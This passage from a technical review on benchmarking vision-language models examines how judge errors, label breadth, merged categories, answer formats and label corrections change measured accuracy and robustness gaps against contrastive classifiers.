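None of these studies reports the judge's errors separately for a reference set and a shift set, and a single agreement figure can hide a difference between the two. In the invented example, the rule disagrees with people on 4.5% of the reference replies and 12.75% of the shifted ones. Pooling equal numbers of replies from both sets would give 91.4% agreement, well within the range of the picture studies, even though the rule had more than doubled the gap between the sets.

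### Correcting the measured gap

If the tester knows $m$ and $f$, the formula for measured accuracy can be solved for the true one:

$$a = \frac{\text{measured accuracy} - f}{1 - m - f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. The paper estimates how often the judge rejects a right reply and how often it accepts a wrong one, using a sample that both people and the judge have graded. The share of right replies may differ between this sample and the test set, but each of the judge's error rates must be the same in both.

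A picture shift can easily break that assumption. If the tester in the example estimated $m$ on the photographs and used the same 5% for the shift set, the corrected accuracies would be 90% and 76.1%. The correction would widen the gap from 13.25 points to 13.9, when the true gap is 5.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure when comparing two language models on text questions. The quantity $1-m-f$ measures how well a judge separates right replies from wrong ones. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge on biology questions, it was 0.53 for one model's replies and 0.18 for the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can make the better model appear worse, as happened in one of his comparisons. Fiedler recommends estimating the rates separately for each model before relying on a shared correction. By the same reasoning,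 a tester measuring a gap needs separate rates for the reference set and the shift set.

These estimates require a lot of hand grading. Suppose people check 200 right replies from each set in the example and find that the rule rejects 5% and 15% of them, respectively. The corrected gap is then 5 points. Sampling error in the two rates alone gives it a 95% margin of about 5.7 points, so the data would still be compatible with no gap. With 2,000 right replies from each set, the margin would fall to about 1.8 points.

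## Broad and narrow labels

Even when a judge reads every reply correctly, the tester has to decide how to score "dog" when the label is "Norwich terrier". The tester can keep the narrow labels and either ask the model for more detail or give its broad answer partial credit. The alternative is to merge similar classes until "dog" is a fully correct answer.

### Asking for more detail

Ging, Bravo and Brox (2024), in *Open-ended VQA benchmarking of Vision-Language models by exploiting Classification datasets*, turned several datasets into open questions and added a follow-up for answers that missed the label. Their ImageNet test used the ordinary validation photographs, not a shift set, and models from 2022 and 2023. It has five steps:

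1. Crop the photograph to the largest box around the labelled object. Otherwise "a tree with no leaves" is a fair answer to a photograph labelled "porcupine".
2. Ask "What's this?" and map the reply to the nearest of the 1,000 class names with the text encoder of EVA-CLIP. If that name is the label, stop.
3. If not, collect the broader terms above the label in WordNet, such as "dog" for "Newfoundland dog", and find the one most similar to the reply.
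4. If the similarity is at least 0.37, use that term in the follow-up: "What type of dog is this?" Otherwise ask "What type of object is this?", which gives nothing away.
5. Map the second reply in the same way as the first.

For a photograph labelled "Dalmatian", LLaVA described a large black and white dog lying on the floor. When asked what type of dog it was, LLaVA named the breed. But "type" can be ambiguous. X2-VLM, an older model, answered "shoe" for a slip-on shoe. When asked what type of shoe it was, X2-VLM answered "black".

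The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three wordings of the first question.

| Model | First question only | With follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 (OPT) | 57.1 | 67.2 |
| LLaVA | 45.1 | 57.1 |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna) | 39.7 | 55.1 |
| BLIP | 24.5 | 34.7 |

Ging and colleagues report an average improvement across eight models of 32% relative to each model's first score, or 11.3 percentage points. The follow-up also made the wording of the first question matter less. For another version of InstructBLIP, the standard deviation over the three wordings fell from 3.8 points to 0.7.

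Some models give vague answers because of their settings. When Ging and colleagues ran BLIP-2 (OPT) with settings that favour short answers, its average reply shrank from eight words to two and its accuracy fell from 57.1% to 35.3%. The follow-up question recovered only part of the loss, raising accuracy to 50.9%, which is 16 points below the model's follow-up score with its usual settings.

Some of the improvement may come from having a second try rather than from resolving vagueness. Models get a follow-up only on the pictures they missed, so their scores can hardly fall. Repeating the first question for those pictures would measure the effect of a second try alone.

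The follow-up can also give the model a hint, because the broader term always comes from the correct label. The threshold of 0.37 should prevent this, but it looks low. In one of Ging and colleagues' examples, the reply "a radio compass" had a similarity of 0.51 with "stopwatch". A model that calls a dog a wolf might therefore be asked what type of dog it is. Such hints would make the gap look smaller, because they would help more on a shift set, where a model usually has more mistakes to correct.

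Even without hints, a follow-up question can widen or narrow the accuracy gap between two image sets. It adds $b \times q$ to the accuracy on each set, where $b$ is the share of pictures that get a true but broad answer and $q$ is the share of those for which the model can name the class when asked. As an invented example, suppose a model names the class at once for 70% of photographs and 50% of sketches, and answers too broadly for 20% of photographs and 40% of sketches. If it can supply the name for half of the broad answers on both sets, its accuracy rises to 80% on photographs and 70% on sketches, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. If it can do so for 60% of the broad answers to photographs but only 25% of those to sketches, its accuracy rises to 82% and 60%, and the gap grows to 22 points. The second case seems plausible, since a sketch may leave out the coat that distinguishes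 two breeds.

### Partial credit for broad answers

A tester who can't ask again can score how much of the reply is right. This requires a hierarchy of terms and a rule that maps each reply to one of them. Let $A(y)$ contain the label and every term above it except the root of the hierarchy, and $A(\hat{y})$ the same for the reply. Hierarchical precision and recall are then

$$hP = \frac{|A(\hat{y}) \cap A(y)|}{|A(\hat{y})|} \qquad \text{and} \qquad hR = \frac{|A(\hat{y}) \cap A(y)|}{|A(y)|}$$

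Precision is the share of the reply's implications that are true, and recall is the share of the label's information that the reply contains. In a simple hierarchy, "Norwich terrier" might come under "terrier", "dog" and "animal", so $A(y)$ has four members.

| Reply | Terms implied by the reply | Shared with the label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | animal, dog | 2 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
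| Norfolk terrier | animal, dog, terrier, Norfolk terrier | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Persian cat | animal, cat, Persian cat | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1/4 = 0.25 |

"Dog" has perfect precision because it implies nothing false. But combining precision and recall into an F1 score gives "dog" 0.67 and "Norfolk terrier" 0.75, so the wrong breed scores higher than the true but broad answer. A tester who considers a false answer worse than a vague one should look at precision separately. The values also depend on the number of levels in the hierarchy. Adding a level for hunting dogs between "dog" and "terrier" lowers the recall of "dog" to 0.40 and raises that of "Norfolk terrier" to 0.80.

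These measures are useful in a robustness test because they distinguish vaguer answers from wrong ones. Suppose two models both name the Norwich terrier in 80% of photographs and 40% of sketches. For the rest, the first answers "dog" and the second answers "Norfolk terrier". Exact matching gives both models a 40-point gap. The first model's precision is 1 on both sets, but its recall falls from 0.90 to 0.70 because more of its answers are vague. The second model's precision and recall both fall from 0.95 to 0.85 because more of its answers are wrong. Only a follow-up question could establish whether the first model can still identify the breed in the sketches it labels "dog".

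Hierarchical precision works less well when the label is broad. If the label is "dog" and the model correctly answers "Norwich terrier", precision is 0.5, because the measure counts detail beyond the label as unsupported.

Stating the required level in the question avoids some of these problems. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) describes about a million questions, each with four options from the same level of a hierarchy. The model never has to choose between "dog" and "Norwich terrier", but it no longer has to produce a name itself. In *MYOPIA* (2026), GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen-VL Max start with the broadest categories and move down a tree of classes. They can't go back, so a mistake near the top rules out the right answer. With three steps, each correct 95% of the time, a model would reach the right class only 86% of the time.

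### How merging labels changes a gap

Follow-up questions are largely unnecessary when labels are broad. Ging and colleagues also tested crops from COCO, which has broad categories such as "dog" and "boat". With one open question, InstructBLIP (Vicuna) scored 59.6%, close to the 62.8% that EVA-CLIP scored by choosing from the list of labels. On ImageNet, InstructBLIP scored 55.1% even after the follow-up, compared with 81.6% for EVA-CLIP. The two datasets also contain different images, so label breadth may not fully explain why the gap is smaller on COCO.

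Merging classes can make ImageNet's labels this broad. If Norwich terriers and Norfolk terriers both count as dogs, confusing them is no longer an error, but calling either a cat still is. The confusion table below uses invented counts for three sets of 100 pictures of Norwich terriers. One shift blurs the differences between breeds, and the other makes it hard to tell what kind of animal is in the picture.

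| Pictures | Answer "Norwich terrier" | Answer "Norfolk terrier" | Answer "Persian cat" | Right, narrow labels | Right, merged labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference photographs | 80 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 95% |
| Shift that blurs breeds | 60 | 35 | 5 | 60% | 95% |
| Shift that obscures the animal | 70 | 5 | 25 | 70% | 75% |

When the shift blurs breeds, merging makes a gap of 20 points disappear. When it obscures the animal, merging doubles the gap, from 10 points to 20. To see why, let $w$ be the share of pictures with errors inside a merged category, such as one terrier for another. Merging turns these errors into correct answers and leaves the others alone, so

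$$\text{gap}_{\text{narrow}} - \text{gap}_{\text{merged}} = w_{\text{shift}} - w_{\text{ref}}$$

Merging labels into broader categories shrinks a gap if the shift adds errors within those categories, and enlarges it if the shift reduces them. Such a reduction can easily happen on hard pictures, where a model that used to confuse two terriers may now mistake the terrier for a cat. That mistake still counts as an error after merging, while confusing two terriers does not.

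The outcome also depends on where the tester draws the boundaries between categories. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) lists groups of similar classes that are narrower than "dog". One contains 31 toy dogs, including the Norwich and Norfolk terriers, and another contains nine dogs similar to pugs, boxers and bulldogs. The French bulldog is in both. Overlapping groups can help testers judge how serious a mistake is, but a merged benchmark has to put each class in only one category.

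A tester who collects narrow answers can merge them into broad labels afterwards and report both gaps from the same replies. Offering the model only the broad labels can give different results. A model that recognizes a dog but can't identify the breed might refuse or give an unrelated name when choosing among 1,000 classes, but it would answer "dog" if that were an option.

### LAION-C: sixteen categories and six distortions

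For the robustness benchmark in *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 categories, such as dog, fish, bottle, chair and musical instrument. They chose so few because they wanted to compare models with people, who can't reliably pick from hundreds of names. For each category they selected 273 validation photographs, leaving out any that also showed an object from another category.

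They then damaged every photograph in six ways, at five strengths each, which gives 131,040 pictures. Earlier benchmarks of this kind used noise and blur, but pictures with similar damage are common in the web collections on which recent models train. The new distortions are meant to be too artificial for that:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar colour.
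- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and moves its colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small pieces of other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 19 people. The vision models were ordinary classifiers that give a probability for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they needed a rule for turning these into a category. For category $G$ and picture $x$, Li and colleagues averaged the probabilities of its classes:

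$$s(G) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{c \in G} p(c \mid x)$$

The answer is the category whose classes have the highest average probability. Adding the probabilities up would favour categories with many classes. Suppose a classifier gives a total of 40% to 100 dog classes and 10% to five bottle classes. The averages are 0.4% and 2%, so the answer is "bottle". If ImageNet's classes are about equally common in training, the training set has about 20 times as many dogs as bottles, while LAION-C has equally many of both. For a well-calibrated classifier, averaging corrects for exactly this difference. The choice between averaging and adding will rarely matter on clear pictures, because one class gets nearly all the probability.

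GPT-4o and Gemini have no such correction. Their prompt contained the 16 category names, with examples such as "labrador" for dogs, and instructions to reply with a single category name and to guess if unsure. It also included a warning that the distortion might leave nothing recognisable. The models were tested on 100 photographs per category, each in all 30 distorted versions, for a total of 48,000 pictures. The human participants looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each participant judged 600 pictures.

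The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would score 6.25%.

| Tested | All six | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical lines | Shapes | Stickers | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 97.2 |
| EVA-02-L | 66.8 | 53.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 80.1 |
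| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 84.4 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 63.4 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 53.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 23.4 |

GPT-4o and Gemini did better than the average person overall but worse on the mosaic and glitched pictures. Both scored more than 12 points below the two EVA classifiers. However, the classifiers had been trained on ImageNet's own photographs and labels, so they were especially good at recognizing the undistorted versions of these classes. The 55.2% given for the best person is an average of the best score on each distortion, and those scores probably came from different people.

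These scores don't show how much accuracy GPT-4o and Gemini lost, because Li and colleagues give no results for them on undistorted pictures. The baseline they give for the classifiers is accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, with all 1,000 classes. One large classifier, ViT-H, scored 88.6% on ImageNet and 57.3% on LAION-C, an apparent gap of 31.3 points. But it scored 99.8% on undistorted pictures with the 16 merged labels, so the gap with matching labels is 42.5 points. Merging the labels had removed nearly all its errors on undistorted pictures, though filtering out ambiguous pictures also helped somewhat.

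Most of the information needed to classify the pictures survives the distortions. After further training on distorted photographs, ViT-H's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on the stickers.

The errors that remain after merging can be drastic. Gemini took a fish for a dog on the mildest mosaic, and GPT-4o took a chair behind vertical lines for a fish. Sometimes the distortion adds a competing object. GPT-4o labelled a mosaic of a fruit "butterfly" because many of the tiles seemed to show butterflies. Each original photograph contained only one category, but adding pieces of other photographs brought back the problem of several objects in one picture.

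### Shape against texture

Merged categories also appear in tests that give each picture two defensible labels. An older set of 1,280 pictures uses image processing to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. The labels are 16 broad categories, such as bird, car and bottle. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, used these pictures to test multimodal models from 2023 and early 2024 in two formats. They left out 80 pictures whose shape and texture belonged to the same category.

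In the first format, the prompt asked "Which option best describes the image?", listed all 16 categories with letters and requested a letter. In the second, the model wrote a short description, and an embedding mapping assigned it to the nearest category. Gavrikov and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched either the shape or the texture, and computed

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers matching the shape}}{\text{answers matching the shape or the texture}}$$

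The models' average shape bias was almost the same for the questions (61.6%) and the descriptions (63.9%). People choose the shape 96% of the time, and an ordinary ResNet-50 does so only 22% of the time. Accuracy fell from 78.9% with the questions to 71.0% with the descriptions. Gavrikov and colleagues attribute the drop to descriptions too general to name any category, which they counted using a separate language model.

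| Model | Shape bias, question | Shape bias, description | Accuracy, question | Accuracy, description | Descriptions naming no category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-Chat 1.2+ | 61.1 | 61.3 | 90.8 | 82.4 | 11.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 61.4 | 61.4 | 80.8 | 76.1 | 19.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 56.0 | 66.2 | 73.8 | 57.5 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4V | 47.9 | 53.6 | 69.8 | 52.7 | 60.4 |

Broad labels therefore don't guarantee that an open answer will be specific enough. The matching rule hides part of this problem by scoring some vague descriptions as correct. By the language model's count, only 39.6% of GPT-4V's descriptions named a category, yet the mapping scored 52.7% as correct. About 13 points of that accuracy must have come from descriptions that named none of the 16 categories. Some of these may have contained clues, such as a mention of feathers, but with two correct labels out of 16, a randomly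 mapped description would be right one time in eight.

The format may still affect results even though the averages are similar. LLaVA-NeXT 34B's shape bias was ten points higher in its descriptions than in its answers to the questions. Shape bias is calculated without wrong answers, so the two figures cover different sets of pictures. Comparing only the pictures with a correct answer in both formats would show whether the model's preference had changed.

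The wording of the question affects which of two visible things a model names, as it does with the scenes that form hidden objects in IllusionBench-IN. By changing only the instructions, Gavrikov and colleagues moved the shape bias of InternVL-Chat 1.1 between 49% and 72%, with little effect on accuracy. People also respond to instructions, though when told to ignore the shape, they still chose it about 70% of the time, down from 96%. A low shape bias under a neutral question may therefore partly reflect how the model interprets "best describes".

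Some of the pictures may not contain two recognisable objects. According to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), many don't show their shape and texture clearly, which makes them hard for both people and models. Testing each cue separately, with the same 16 options, would identify the pictures in which a model can recognise both cues and so has to choose between them.

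## Comparing multimodal language models with contrastive classifiers

Published studies reach different conclusions about whether multimodal language models classify images as well as contrastive classifiers do. Much of the difference comes from how researchers converted the labels, because only the language models can lose points for answers that are vague or not on the label list.

### Far behind CLIP in 2024

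In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang and colleagues compared ten multimodal models with two contrastive classifiers, CLIP-L and EVA-G. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP-L as its image encoder, and BLIP-2 uses EVA-G. The images came from standard ImageNet and from datasets of flowers, cars and everyday objects, none of which was designed to test distribution shift. Each multimodal model answered "What type of object is in this photo?", either as an open question or with the class names listed in random order. The contrastive classifiers received each class name in a single prompt template, without the averaging over many templates that usually raises their scores. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models.

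| Model | ImageNet, open | ImageNet, all names | Flowers, all names | Cars, all names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48.5 | 60.6 | 79.9 | 58.2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 39.2 | 56.0 | 62.0 | 66.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 53.6 | 51.1 | 58.3 | 45.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 22.8 | list too long | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| BLIP-2 | 25.3 | list too long | 14.2 | 2.7 |
| CLIP-L | – | 74.8 | 76.0 | 77.5 |
| EVA-G | – | 79.2 | 81.0 | 90.2 |

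On ImageNet, the best multimodal model was 18.6 points behind EVA-G. The flowers are a partial exception, since GPT-4 Turbo beat CLIP-L there.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether their matching rule was to blame by also accepting synonyms of each ImageNet label. This raised the open scores by only 1.7 to 3.3 points. However, accepting synonyms still gives no credit to a model that answers "dog" for a Norwich terrier, so the check covers only part of what string inclusion can miss.

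They also gave LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and CLIP-L the same short lists of ImageNet names:

| Model | 2 names | 5 names | 20 names | 100 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 94.3 | 92.3 | 82.0 | 46.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 14.3 | 11.9 | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| CLIP-L | 99.8 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 92.7 |

CLIP-L's accuracy lead over LLaVA-1.5 grew from 5.5 points with a list of two names to 46.1 with a list of a hundred. But LLaVA-1.5 made about 28 times as many errors as CLIP-L with two names and only seven times as many with a hundred. Whether short lists bring the models closer therefore depends on whether we compare them by the difference in accuracy or the ratio of errors.

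BLIP-2 scored 14.3% when asked to choose between two names, below the 50% expected from blind guessing and its own 25.3% on the open question. Including the answer in the prompt can't have made it recognise less, so it must often have replied with something that contained neither name. Its row therefore mostly measures how well it follows this kind of instruction.

### Scoring every name

Zhang and colleagues also tried counting the most probable class name as the answer instead of letting the model reply freely. This method doesn't require a list of class names in the prompt.

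The method has a weakness that CLIP's cosines don't share. A language model considers some names more probable than others before it sees any picture, simply because they are common words. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this with a technique called classifier-free guidance, which compares the probability of the name $c$ with and without the picture $V$:

$$\text{score}(c) = t \, p(c \mid V, P) + (1-t) \, p(c \mid P)$$

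When $t$ is greater than 1, the second term is negative and penalises names that are likely even without the picture. In an invented example, a model shown a drawing of a lighthouse assigns "candle" a probability of 0.020 and "lighthouse" 0.015, so "candle" is chosen. Without the picture, the probabilities are 0.018 and 0.001. With $t = 2$, "candle" scores $0.040 - 0.018 = 0.022$ and "lighthouse" scores $0.030 - 0.001 = 0.029$, so "lighthouse" is correctly chosen.

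| ImageNet accuracy | LLaVA-1.5 7B | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Free reply to the open question | 22.8 | 25.3 |
| Most probable name, token scores added up | 34.8 | 21.0 |
| Most probable name, token scores averaged | 35.3 | 5.1 |
| Averaged, with guidance | 47.6 | 38.7 |

Together, scoring every name and adding guidance more than doubled LLaVA-1.5's accuracy, from 22.8% to 47.6%. About half of what looked like poor recognition on the open question therefore came from how the tester read out the answer. But CLIP-L was still 27 points ahead, and neither the matching rule nor a long prompt can explain the remaining gap. The scores in the last three rows come from samples of 1,000 pictures because scoring every name is slow, but sampling error is far too small to change this conclusion.

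### Class information that the model doesn't express

LLaVA-1.5 might have lost the information somewhere between its encoder and its reply. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal features while leaving the model unchanged. They used ImageNet's training photographs and averaged the features of the language model's last layer over all tokens.

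The probe reached 77.1% accuracy on LLaVA-1.5's features, compared with 85.2% for a similar probe on CLIP-L's features. The corresponding figures were 81.4% for BLIP-2 and 86.5% for EVA-G. So most of the class information remains after the features pass through the language model. On flowers, the probe reached 96.2% on LLaVA-1.5's features, while the model itself named 5.9% correctly when asked an open-ended question.

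A probe has an advantage, though, because it learns from labelled examples which names ImageNet uses and how narrow they are, while the model answers without that training. The same kind of training raised CLIP-L's accuracy from 74.8% to 85.2%, so this advantage alone can account for roughly ten points. The gap between LLaVA-1.5's best answers (47.6%) and its probe (77.1%) is about three times as large, which suggests that the model holds a good deal of information that is missing from its answers.

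Producing text doesn't itself prevent accurate classification. After Zhang and colleagues trained only LLaVA-1.5's projector to reply with ImageNet class names, the model scored 85.7%, about the same as the probe on CLIP-L.

They attribute the multimodal models' lower accuracy to their training data. LLaVA-1.5 scored 82.7% on ImageNet classes whose names occur more than 10,000 times in its multimodal training data and 3.0% on those whose names occur fewer than ten times. The rank correlation between class frequency in that data and accuracy was 0.76 for LLaVA-1.5 but −0.13 for CLIP-L on the same classes, so the rare classes weren't visually harder to recognize.

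That is good evidence that exposure to a name matters, but the size of the effect is less certain. The model was answering an open question, and its answer was scored by whether it contained the label. Rare names tend to be more specific, so a model that always answers "dog" would do well on common labels and badly on rare ones, even if it could tell the breeds apart. Some of the correlation probably reflects how specific the labels are.

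### Newer models and corrected labels

These results are for models from 2023 and early 2024. Kisel and colleagues found a smaller gap in tests published in 2026. With the full list and embedding mapping, GPT-4o scored 76.4% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the best contrastive classifier, SigLIP 2 giant, scored 84.1%. That lead of 7.7 points compares with 18.6 in the earlier results, although the two studies used different classes and matching rules. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kisel and colleagues left out GPT-5 because of problems with its programming interface, so their figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

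Their relabelling narrowed the lead further, to 4.8 points. Under the corrected labels, an answer is right if it names any ImageNet object that the annotators found in the photograph. If they found none, as happened with a few photographs, every answer is right. The table compares results under both sets of labels, using either the open question or the mapped full list for each language model, whichever suited it better. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the net share of each model's errors that disappeared under the corrected labels.

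| Model | Kind | Original labels | Corrected labels | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | language model | 37.1 | 47.9 | 10.8 | 17% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | language model | 62.0 | 70.6 | 8.6 | 23% |
| InternVL3.5 | language model | 64.3 | 72.6 | 8.3 | 23% |
| Qwen3-VL | language model | 68.7 | 76.7 | 7.9 | 25% |
| GPT-4o | language model | 76.4 | 82.4 | 6.0 | 25% |
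| DINOv3 with text | contrastive | 81.0 | 85.0 | 4.1 | 21% |
| SigLIP | contrastive | 82.4 | 86.5 | 4.0 | 23% |
| SigLIP 2 | contrastive | 83.3 | 86.8 | 3.5 | 21% |
| SigLIP 2 giant | contrastive | 84.1 | 87.1 | 3.0 | 19% |
| EfficientNetV2 | ordinary classifier | 85.3 | 86.5 | 1.3 | 8% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ordinary classifier | 88.2 | 88.9 | 0.7 | 6% |
| EVA-02 | ordinary classifier | 90.1 | 90.0 | −0.1 | −1% |

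Kisel and colleagues conclude that the language models benefit most. These models clearly gained the most in percentage points, but they also had the most errors to begin with, and as a share of those errors they gained about as much as the contrastive classifiers. Both groups differ more from the ordinary classifiers than from each other. The ordinary classifiers were trained on ImageNet's own labels and apparently learned some of their quirks.

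A smaller test supports this reading. Kisel and colleagues used an expert's labels for 159 photographs from four classes of weasel-like animals. The expert agreed with the original label on only 70% of the photographs. With the full list, switching to the expert's labels raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 64.2% to 84.3%. Here the contrastive classifier, SigLIP 2 giant, gained more, rising from 67.9% to 91.8%. EVA-02 rose from 73.6% to 80.5%.

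Language models did take the top four places on the 1,894 photographs where the annotators replaced the original label with a single different one. InternVL3.5 led with 39.0%, while EVA-02 came second to last with 26.8%. However, these are the least reliable of the new labels. In a separate test, GPT-4o's accuracy on these photographs rose from 34.4% to 55.2% after the second round of checking, but the annotators had seen GPT-4o's predictions while checking, which may have biased some labels towards its answers.

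Label errors also affect measured robustness. If only the reference labels need correcting, and not the shift set's, the correction adds 6.0 points to GPT-4o's gap and 3.0 points to SigLIP 2 giant's. The original labels would then have made GPT-4o look 3.0 points more robust relative to SigLIP 2 giant than it is.

### A ranking that flips with the format

Kisel and colleagues' results on a sample of 625 photographs, one per class, show how much the format can matter. The four options in the middle column are the original label, any labels the annotators added, and classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse with those labels. All scores are percent accuracy on the original labels, and the full-list scores use strict matching.

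| Model | Four options | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.31 | 74.69 |
| Qwen3-VL | 86.32 | 64.16 |
| InternVL3.5 | 85.89 | 63.68 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 82.17 | 42.56 |
| SigLIP 2 giant | – | 83.84 |
| EVA-02 | – | 90.24 |

(The heading over the classifiers' scores gives the full set of 31,250 photographs, but they differ from the full-set scores and fit the smaller sample.)

When the four language models choose from four options, three of them score higher than SigLIP 2 giant's usual accuracy. When they choose from the full list, all four score lower, and GPT-4o goes from 4.5 points ahead to 9.2 points behind. With four options and random distractors instead of confusable ones, all four score above 99%, which would also put them ahead of EVA-02.

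The first comparison is uneven in the same way as the one on ImageNet-D, because SigLIP 2 giant had to choose among 1,000 names and GPT-4o among only four. Given the same four options, SigLIP 2 giant would still have got its 524 correct pictures right. To match GPT-4o, it would also need about 28 of the other 101, slightly more than the 25 it would get on average by guessing. It would therefore probably have scored higher than GPT-4o, though confusable options can push a model below chance.

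The four language models rank in the same order in both columns. Their ranking relative to the contrastive classifiers reverses only when the two kinds of model are tested in different formats.

### Four views of a fair comparison

Multiple-choice and full-list scores are related, since they rank the four language models in the same order, but multiple choice may still measure a different ability. On the same photographs, LLaVA-OneVision finds the right name among four random ones 99% of the time and among a thousand 43% of the time. When the alternatives are a candle and a Persian cat, a rough impression of the picture may be enough. Kisel and colleagues therefore consider multiple choice overly optimistic and see no need for it unless the full list doesn't fit into the prompt.

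Giving both kinds of model the same options removes the mismatch that flipped the ranking. Both then have the same information and the same chance of a lucky guess, and restricting a contrastive classifier to a few names takes no extra work. In the 26-option tests on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, which used this approach, the best language models were about level with CLIP and SigLIP. But the comparison is fair only for that number of options. Zhang and colleagues also gave both models the same names, and CLIP-L's lead ranged from 5 to 46 points. Using the same options also doesn't help if one model can't follow the instruction to choose among them, as BLIP-2's 14% shows.

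Using the full list with embedding mapping keeps the dataset's original task without rejecting every out-of-list answer. But the language model can make errors by searching a long list badly, a problem the contrastive classifier doesn't have. Scoring every name by its probability avoids this and is closer to what a contrastive classifier does. This takes a lot of computation on all of ImageNet, but a 200-class set such as ImageNet-R needs a fifth as many scores per picture, and a sample of 1,000 pictures would be enough to detect a large difference.

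Finally, a tester can compare each language model with its own vision encoder. Both start from much the same picture features, so a difference between them has to arise later, in the projector, the language model or the format of the answer. A model that loses to an unrelated classifier might simply have a worse encoder. Kisel and colleagues' results allow this comparison for three models, here with corrected labels and open answers mapped to the nearest name:

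| Language model | Contrastive classifier from the same encoder family | Language model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 2 | SigLIP | 47.9 | 86.5 | 38.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | SigLIP | 70.6 | 86.5 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | SigLIP 2 | 76.7 | 86.8 | 10.2 |

PaliGemma 2 and LLaVA-OneVision have the same type of encoder, yet their scores are almost 23 points apart. The prompt may explain part of this gap, since PaliGemma 2 received only a standard instruction to describe the picture. The match between a multimodal model's encoder and the corresponding contrastive classifier is also approximate, because developers often train the encoder further, as Qwen3-VL's developers did.

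Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, made the most thorough comparison of this kind. They compared open multimodal models with a direct readout of their encoders on six tasks, such as judging depth and finding the same point in two pictures. The models did far worse than their encoders and often little better than guessing. *Hidden in plain sight* tests three explanations:

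1. The picture features might degrade on their way through the model. Probes at every layer were about as accurate as the encoder, so this isn't the main problem.
2. The prompt might be badly worded. Tuning up to ten extra vectors at the start of the prompt helped only a little.
3. The language model might make poor use of the features. Training the language model improved accuracy more than training the encoder or the projector, which points to this explanation.

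The models' multiple-choice answers also partly reflected what they would have answered without the picture, as Fu and colleagues note.

These findings may not carry over to naming objects. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that multimodal models do best when they can name what they have to find. They can name a lighthouse, but not a point they have to match across two pictures. Zhang and colleagues made LLaVA-1.5 as good as its encoder at naming objects by training only the projector. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), which tested three models built on CLIP, reports that the language model can also make up for weak visual features. A multimodal model could therefore be more or less robust than its encoder.

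For a shift set, the natural measure is the difference between the two gaps:

$$\text{added loss} = \text{gap}_{\text{language model}} - \text{gap}_{\text{encoder}}$$

If the encoder's classifier loses 12 points on sketches and the language model loses 15, the added loss is 3 points. It is negative if the language model loses less than the classifier. But the formula isolates the later parts of the language model only if both systems answered in the same format, so this fourth approach must still be combined with one of the others.

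### Labelled examples in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues trained their probe on labelled examples but gave their language models none. Garosi, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models as General In-Context Classifiers*, gave labelled examples to both kinds of model without retraining either. They used ten ordinary classification datasets, including flowers, cars, textures and satellite pictures, but none that test distribution shift.

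The tester starts with a pool of $k$ labelled pictures per class. For CLIP, a method called Tip-Adapter adds to each name's usual score the similarity between the new picture $x$ and the labelled pictures of that class:

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos\big(f(x), g(c)\big) + \omega \sum_{x' \in C_c} \cos\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

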